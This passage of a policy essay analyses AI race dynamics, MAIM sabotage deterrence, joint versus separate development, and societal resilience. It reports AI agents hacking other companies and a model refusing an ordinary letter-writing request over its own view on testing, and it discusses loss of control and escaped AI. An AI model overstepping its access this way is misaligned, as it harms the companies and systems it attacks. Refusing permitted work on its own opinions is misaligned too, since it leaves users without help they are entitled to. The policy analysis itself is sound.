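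The final column represents their argument that a state's choice affects its rival's. If so, a state that races gives up any chance of mutual restraint, and holding back can be worthwhile even with the payoffs that most favor racing. This requires the rival to see the restraint and respond to it, which is why the proposed methods of verification between the United States and China matter so much.

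### How a race could defeat itself

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman call the race to superintelligence a "Manhattan trap" because the beliefs that justify it also imply it will go badly. The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* summarizes their conclusion that a race would raise the risk of war between great powers, loss of control and the erosion of liberal democracy. An AI that could defeat a rival's army might also overpower its makers, or let a few officials dominate everyone else.

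The most direct argument is about war. A rival benefits from attacking an AI project if the reduced risk of being dominated outweighs the harm it would suffer by attacking. Suppose an attack would do the rival 30 units of harm and cut its chance of being dominated from 60% to 30%. Attacking is worthwhile if domination would do it more than 100 units of harm. The worse domination would be for the rival, the more reason it has to attack before anyone gains a decisive advantage.

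Not every race is self-defeating, because a prize might be worth hurrying for but not worth a war between nuclear powers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also suggests that leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it was too late to attack. But it warns that if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way, they might accept a serious risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

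Aschenbrenner's version of the argument is particularly vulnerable because he describes a rival facing permanent defeat and expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first. He hopes China would accept a deal once it knew it was losing, but that is also when it would have the most reason to attack. To accept, China would have to trust a promise of noninterference from a country that could soon break it with impunity.

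### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang proposed using this danger to prevent a race. They called their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to build superintelligence alone, its rivals would hack its training runs and, if that failed, attack its data centers or power supply. No state would try because each would expect this response. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states will face this situation by default and that governments should make it more stable.

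The threat to attack data centers predates MAIM. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that in 2023 Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a data center that violated it. He proposed the threat as a way to enforce an agreement, but states could practice MAIM without one.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates a roughly 25% chance that MAIM will slow AI, assuming that the United States is ahead. The estimate multiplies three probabilities: a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China will then delay the American effort by at least six months through sabotage or attacks, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show how an outcome that depends on several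 fairly likely steps can be unlikely.

A threat works best if the other side knows what will trigger it. AI progress is gradual, so a state could enlarge its training runs a little at a time without giving its rival an obvious moment to act. Delaney notes that vague threats can still deter, since Russia is careful even though it doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its jets.

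Sabotage also has to remain possible. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), AI projects would need security strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing their models, but weak enough for rival states to watch and disrupt the projects. A state could escape the threat by moving its computers underground or spreading them over many sites. If cyberattacks stopped working, only missiles would be left, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this situation would be dangerously unstable. A state might bomb a data center because it wrongly believed its rival was training a superintelligence there.

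Wildeford and Delaney also object, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, that leaders may fail to see the danger in time. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that national security officials will understand the stakes. They argue that even a state's allies would be alarmed if it let AI design its own successors with little human oversight, because they could lose control too.

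Like a treaty limiting large data centers, even successful deterrence would probably weaken as chips and algorithms improved. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the delay might still give people time to solve safety problems and reach an agreement, but they are undecided about whether MAIM is worth the risk of war.

Some RAND researchers instead want to make losing the race less frightening. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient, to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. If a state expected to survive its rival's success, it would have less reason to race or attack.

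### Spending a lead on safety

A middle position between racing to the end and slowing down now is to get ahead and then use the lead to be careful. Aschenbrenner suggests that the United States might have to pause for six months during an intelligence explosion, or move much of its computing power to safety research. It could do this and still finish first with a two-year lead, but not with a two-month lead. The basic race model supports him on this point, since a leader that is further ahead can take more precautions and still win.

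But a state that gets its lead by going faster has less time for safety research beforehand. If racing brings the critical stage forward by six months and the state then pauses for six months, it has gained no extra time. It benefits only if research during the pause is more productive than the research it missed. Bostrom gives a reason to expect this, which is that researchers would have a more capable system to study. If the rival speeds up in response, however, the lead may not grow, and the state may never get its pause.

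The leader also has to be willing to stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm with a large lead may keep racing because it would lose too much by letting its rival catch up. A government might likewise decide that a two-year lead was too valuable to give up.

Aschenbrenner says that the United States used its nuclear lead to build the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. But the United States had lost its monopoly by 1949, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't open for signature until 1968, by which time five countries had tested nuclear weapons. The United States also kept building long-range missiles for years after learning in 1961 that it was far ahead. It did share information with the Soviets about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, which made both sides safer without the United States giving up its lead.

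The evidence from AI is recent and limited. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, quoted President Trump's science adviser as saying that the country had to promote its technological leadership as well as protect it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds that the administration has sought "global AI dominance" while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would have safe goals. Companies have done more to reduce risk. Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, but these are small steps compared with a six-month pause by a state that fears its rival.

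A government could make the plan more credible by committing in advance to what would trigger a pause, how long it would last and who would decide. It could also protect its lead without speeding up by making its models harder to steal, as Aschenbrenner urges. That would leave more time for safety, but it conflicts with MAIM, which works only if rivals can still get into its AI projects. Delaney therefore suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should oppose the highest level of security for AI projects.

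## Arguments that cooperation among developers creates its own dangers

Someone can reject the case for racing China and still distrust cooperation. Developers that act together might become too powerful for anyone else to restrain. They might also shut out challengers, all make the same mistake, or lose the commercial incentive to be safer than their rivals.

### Concentration of power

This argument assumes that whoever controls AGI will have enormous power, that a joint project or a closed group of companies would leave nobody outside with comparable AI, and that an organization's own rules restrain its leaders less than strong rivals do.

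Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues in *The Future is for Everyone*, published by Meta in August 2026, that people's values conflict, so no single superintelligence could be good to everyone. He says that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everybody had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He wants billions of people to have AI agents that serve their own goals, and he wants there to be several leading companies whose models have different values and can check one another.

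Governments could abuse concentrated AI too. In *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, Weyl, Evans and White warn that AI makes it cheaper to monitor people and pushes bureaucracies toward central control. They also describe how, in 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Within hours, Anthropic had disabled the models for every customer. Those customers could turn to other companies, but they would have had no alternative if one project had run the only advanced AI.

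However, Zuckerberg's lawyer example works because each lawyer can answer the other. A superintelligent biologist can't do much for its owner if a stranger has already released a pathogen. Zuckerberg would control dangerous materials, speed up the development of cures, and adjust the strategy if harmful examples emerge. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* objects that he never explains how this would handle a harm that people can't recover from and learn from, such as an engineered pandemic. (The column's author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, and Zuckerberg's proposals would suit Meta's business, so neither is disinterested.)

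Competition may also fail to keep power divided. Zuckerberg concedes that a self-improving AI might get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. A company with 1% of the world's computing power could then outmatch everyone else combined. He hopes that several companies would reach this point at about the same time and use most of their computing power for people's own goals. But a company that reached it a few months early could gain the monopoly he fears, unless its methods spread almost immediately.

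A race gives every company more reason to seek a lead over the others. Limits that kept several developers roughly level might therefore protect the balance of power better than unrestricted competition. The danger of concentrated power is a strong objection to merging developers, but a much weaker one to limiting them.

### Protection of incumbents

Agreed limits could also protect today's leading companies from challengers. Fudenberg and Koh attribute this warning to both Cory Doctorow, a technology critic, and Ben Horowitz, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies. In the July 2026 podcast *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), Horowitz defended open models, which anyone can download, as critical for security, innovation and competition, and discussed what would happen if a handful of companies came to dominate AI. Doctorow describes the AI bubble as the latest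 of several swindles by monopolists who need to impress investors. He also treats the risk from AI as invented, a claim that a sympathetic reviewer disputes in *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*.

Established companies often help write the rules. According to R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the companies they want to regulate. Those companies can also afford to comply with rules that would ruin a smaller competitor. A compliance cost of $50 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 50% for one with $100 million.

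A limit on speed could protect the leader just as much. If no developer may more than double its capability in a year, a challenger half as capable as the leader will stay half as capable while the leader grows at the maximum rate. A ceiling on capability, however, would let the challenger catch up. Pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model also lets the rival catch up, because the leader waits for it, but the model has only two firms and no newcomers.

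Even a sensible precaution can favor large companies. When Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Mythos Preview, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft could start repairing their software before smaller competitors. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* questions whether such companies had earned that trust.

Defenders of regulation point out that rules can treat small companies differently. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked for lighter rules for companies that aren't at the frontier. This would help most startups, but not one that was about to catch up with Anthropic.

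Companies can also capture regulators by persuading them to do nothing. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied large AI companies' influence on government and found that the most common justifications for capture included appeals to the national interest and claims that regulation stifles innovation. Meta has created four political action committees to fight state AI laws and, according to Platformer, planned to spend $65 million in 2026.

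Abandoning limits might not produce a competitive market. Some economists consider AI a natural monopoly because training a model costs far more than running it, and because a company with more users can collect more data to improve its models. Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. If they are right, rules that keep challengers out do more harm, because those challengers have a real chance of succeeding. Otherwise, the industry will be concentrated with or without safety rules. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* finds that a few companies already control the underlying technology, and favors rules set in advance over later antitrust cases.

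### Shared mistakes

If every developer used the same safety method, a hidden flaw in it would affect every system. But whether this is worse than using different methods depends on how many failures it takes to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that there are five developers, and that any one method has a 10% chance of failing. If the methods fail independently, the chance of a catastrophe is:

| Failures needed for a catastrophe | All five use one method | Each uses a different method |
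|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 41% |
| Three | 10% | 0.9% |
| Five | 10% | 0.001% |

A shared method is safer if a single uncontrolled AI is enough to cause a catastrophe, as Yudkowsky feared, but different methods are far safer if the AIs that still work can contain the ones that don't, as Zuckerberg expects.

Having several developers also makes it easier to find mistakes. If each of the five has a 40% chance of noticing a particular flaw, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them will. But the others benefit only if that developer tells them and they act on the warning, so this advantage depends on cooperation between rivals.

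Competing companies may also make similar mistakes. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Amodei acknowledged similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that a Meta model had also hacked another company days before Zuckerberg's essay appeared. Rivals read many of the same papers and hire one another's staff, so their failures are unlikely to be independent. The true risk with different methods would then be closer to 10% than the table suggests.

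India's biometric identity system, Aadhaar, shows what can go wrong when everyone depends on one system. It covers more than 1.3 billion people and has helped hundreds of millions get access to banking. But Weyl and colleagues describe how some of the poorest people have been denied food rations and pensions because the system failed to recognize them.

Developers can avoid some of this danger by agreeing on what a safe system must achieve and letting each company choose its method. They would still all miss any problem that their shared test misses, especially if they trained their models to pass it. Several evaluators using different, unpublished tests would be harder to fool.

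Common standards should also avoid contested moral questions. Zuckerberg complains that one leading model refused to help write a letter to school parents on the grounds that standardized testing was unethical. Users can now switch to another model, but they would have no alternative if a common standard built the same opinion into every model.

### The race to the top

Anthropic has long hoped that competition would make AI safer. If a careful company succeeds commercially, its rivals have to become careful too, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Customers can leave an unsafe company, insurers can charge it more, and regulators can fine it. If developers stopped competing on safety, they would lose this incentive to be careful.

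The incentive works best when people can see the harm, trace it to the company responsible, and survive to punish that company. Suppose an AI agent destroys a customer's records, causing $10 million of damage. If there is a 90% chance that the customer notices and a 90% chance of proving who was responsible, the company can expect to pay for 81% of the damage, so it has a good reason to prevent such accidents.

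Suppose a model helps cause a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage. If there is only a 50% chance of tracing the disaster to the developer, and the developer can pay at most $100 billion, it can expect to pay for only 5% of the damage. If the disaster has a 1% chance of happening, preventing it is worth $10 billion to society but only $500 million to the developer. If the disaster were human extinction, no customers, insurers or courts would be left to punish the developer. It would lose its own future too, but that is a tiny part of the total loss.

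Evidence that buyers reward safety is indirect and mixed. Commercial pressure may have helped persuade OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and Zuckerberg expects people to reject agents they can't trust with sensitive tasks. But users can notice that kind of problem themselves. GPT-6 Astra was in great demand soon after the Hugging Face attack, though customers may have trusted OpenAI's new safeguards or cared more about what the model could do. Zuckerberg also thinks even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable" because people always want the most advanced model. A clearer test would be whether buyers pay more for the safer of two equally capable models.

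Insurance could make companies pay for the risks they create before a disaster happens. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants it to require the same for the most severe AI risks. If careful developers paid lower premiums, they would benefit from their caution even if nobody saw the harm they prevented. But insurers can pay only so much, and they would need to know what was happening inside each company.

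Amodei warned that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom, and he proposed pacing because he no longer thinks a race to the top is enough. Regulators can make a race to the bottom less likely by penalizing unsafe practices, such as skipping a test, before they hurt anyone.

### One international project or several developers

To weigh the four arguments together, suppose governments could either merge all frontier development into one international project or leave five developers separate and make each pass the same safety checks before every large increase in capability. Assume that both arrangements are enforceable and that nobody outside them can catch up.

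| Danger | One international project | Five developers under common limits |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | No rivals to beat and fewer systems to secure | Less pressure to hurry, but five chances of failure |
| Misuse | Few people have access, but one theft could expose the best AI | More users to watch and more sites to protect |
| Concentration of power | Whoever seizes the project has no equal | Power stays divided unless developers collude |
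| Uncorrected errors | Leaders can overrule their critics | Rivals can expose mistakes if they have enough access |

If five developers each have an independent 2% chance of losing control of their AI, the chance that at least one does is 9.6%. A single project that is just as careful would have a 2% chance. But the project loses this advantage if a lack of outside criticism makes it about five times as likely to lose control.

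A centralized project could be designed to provide some of that criticism. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes safeguards for a project run by the US government, without taking a position on whether there should be one. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to block the training of a new model. One team would estimate the risks and another would manage them, and separate research teams would pursue different approaches to safety. Employees could raise concerns through a representative who kept them anonymous, and either technical staff or leaders could trigger an emergency pause.

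An international project could copy most of these features. But its director could close an internal team or ignore its findings, which wouldn't be possible with an independent company. The country that hosted the data centers might also seize them, even if the project's charter prohibited it. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a plan for responding to power grabs from within the project, but a plan helps only if the people who would need to stop a power grab have power of their own.

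Government help with security may be necessary in either arrangement. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that, without such help, companies might be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models. Governments could provide it without running the companies.

Five developers under common limits seem preferable to a single project if the limits hold, because power stays divided and outsiders can still find mistakes. The case for one project is stronger if a single escaped AI would be catastrophic and five companies can't all be made secure. A project run by one country would lack much of the benefit, since it could still race against projects elsewhere.

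### Competing on products under common limits

Companies could compete on price, privacy and reliability while accepting common limits on dangerous advances. Outside auditors would check that no company was gaining an advantage by testing less. Hastings-Woodhouse noted in 2025 that OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) doubled. Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's a sixfold one. Over a hundredfold increase, OpenAI would have to run six rounds of tests, Anthropic three and Google DeepMind two. Under a common rule, no company could save time by testing less often than its rivals. Auditors would also be more independent if a public body assigned them, since companies could otherwise choose the most lenient ones.

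Open membership would make it harder for today's leaders to exclude challengers. Any developer that met published safety requirements could join, and the strictest duties would depend on a model's capabilities, not its developer's size or age. Weyl and colleagues cite as a precedent the Request for Comments process, which began informally in 1969 and let engineers from different institutions set the internet's technical standards together. But internet companies gained customers by following those standards, because their products could then connect. An AI agreement would also need inspections and penalties, because a developer would gain by breaking a limit on development speed.

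The agreement should also restrict what companies discuss. They could share test methods, report accidents and plan how to respond to a dangerous capability, but not set prices, divide customers or coordinate ordinary product launches. These limits would satisfy competition law and make it harder to use safety meetings to run a cartel. An independent body could set the limits and publish its reasons. The limits could expire unless the body renewed them, so that rules designed for one generation of AI would be less likely to protect the same companies forever.

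Even some opponents of centralization support some outside control. Zuckerberg says Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models, and he thinks an industry-wide version would be useful. But he warns that delaying American releases by even a month could add significant risk to US leadership, so he would probably reject any limit that slowed companies much.

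### Making society more resilient

These designs all depend on controlling developers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want to make society better able to withstand misuse and accidents. They regard alignment as only one of many defenses and call resilience the most neglected. Weyl and colleagues similarly argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could cause serious harm if institutions weren't ready for it.

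Kapoor and colleagues think AI will transform society, but at a pace set more by people and organizations than by AI's capabilities. They criticize both those who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and those who treat existing institutions as fixed. If clinical trials delay new medicines, for instance, they want to ask how to speed them up. Faster trials would also help people respond to an engineered pathogen, regardless of who built the AI that designed it.

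*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to biological threats, with a plan for screening synthetic DNA orders, detecting outbreaks, tracing attacks to those responsible, and preparing the response. For other dangers, governments first need to know where they are weakest. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) offers a way to assess how vulnerable a country is to the risks of advanced AI and how well it could cope.

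Suppose people make ten attempts to cause a catastrophe with AI, and each has a 2% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 18%. Controls on developers that prevented half the attempts would lower it to 9.6%, and so would defenses that halved each attempt's chance of success. But the defenses would keep working even if a foreign developer ignored the controls. Both measures together would lower the risk to 4.9%.

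Resilience is less useful against an AI that could defeat every defense, or against a harm that left nobody to recover. Kapoor and colleagues' confidence that institutions will have time to adapt also depends on how quickly AI automates AI research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced, and the team concluded that agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research. The team plans to repeat the tests as models improve, which is happening quickly.

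Defenses take time to build as well. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is already becoming integral to US critical infrastructure faster than people can guard against the risks. Kapoor and colleagues don't want to preserve the status quo for its own sake, but they accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. Power companies, hospitals and governments could use that time to prepare for AI systems that no agreement controls.
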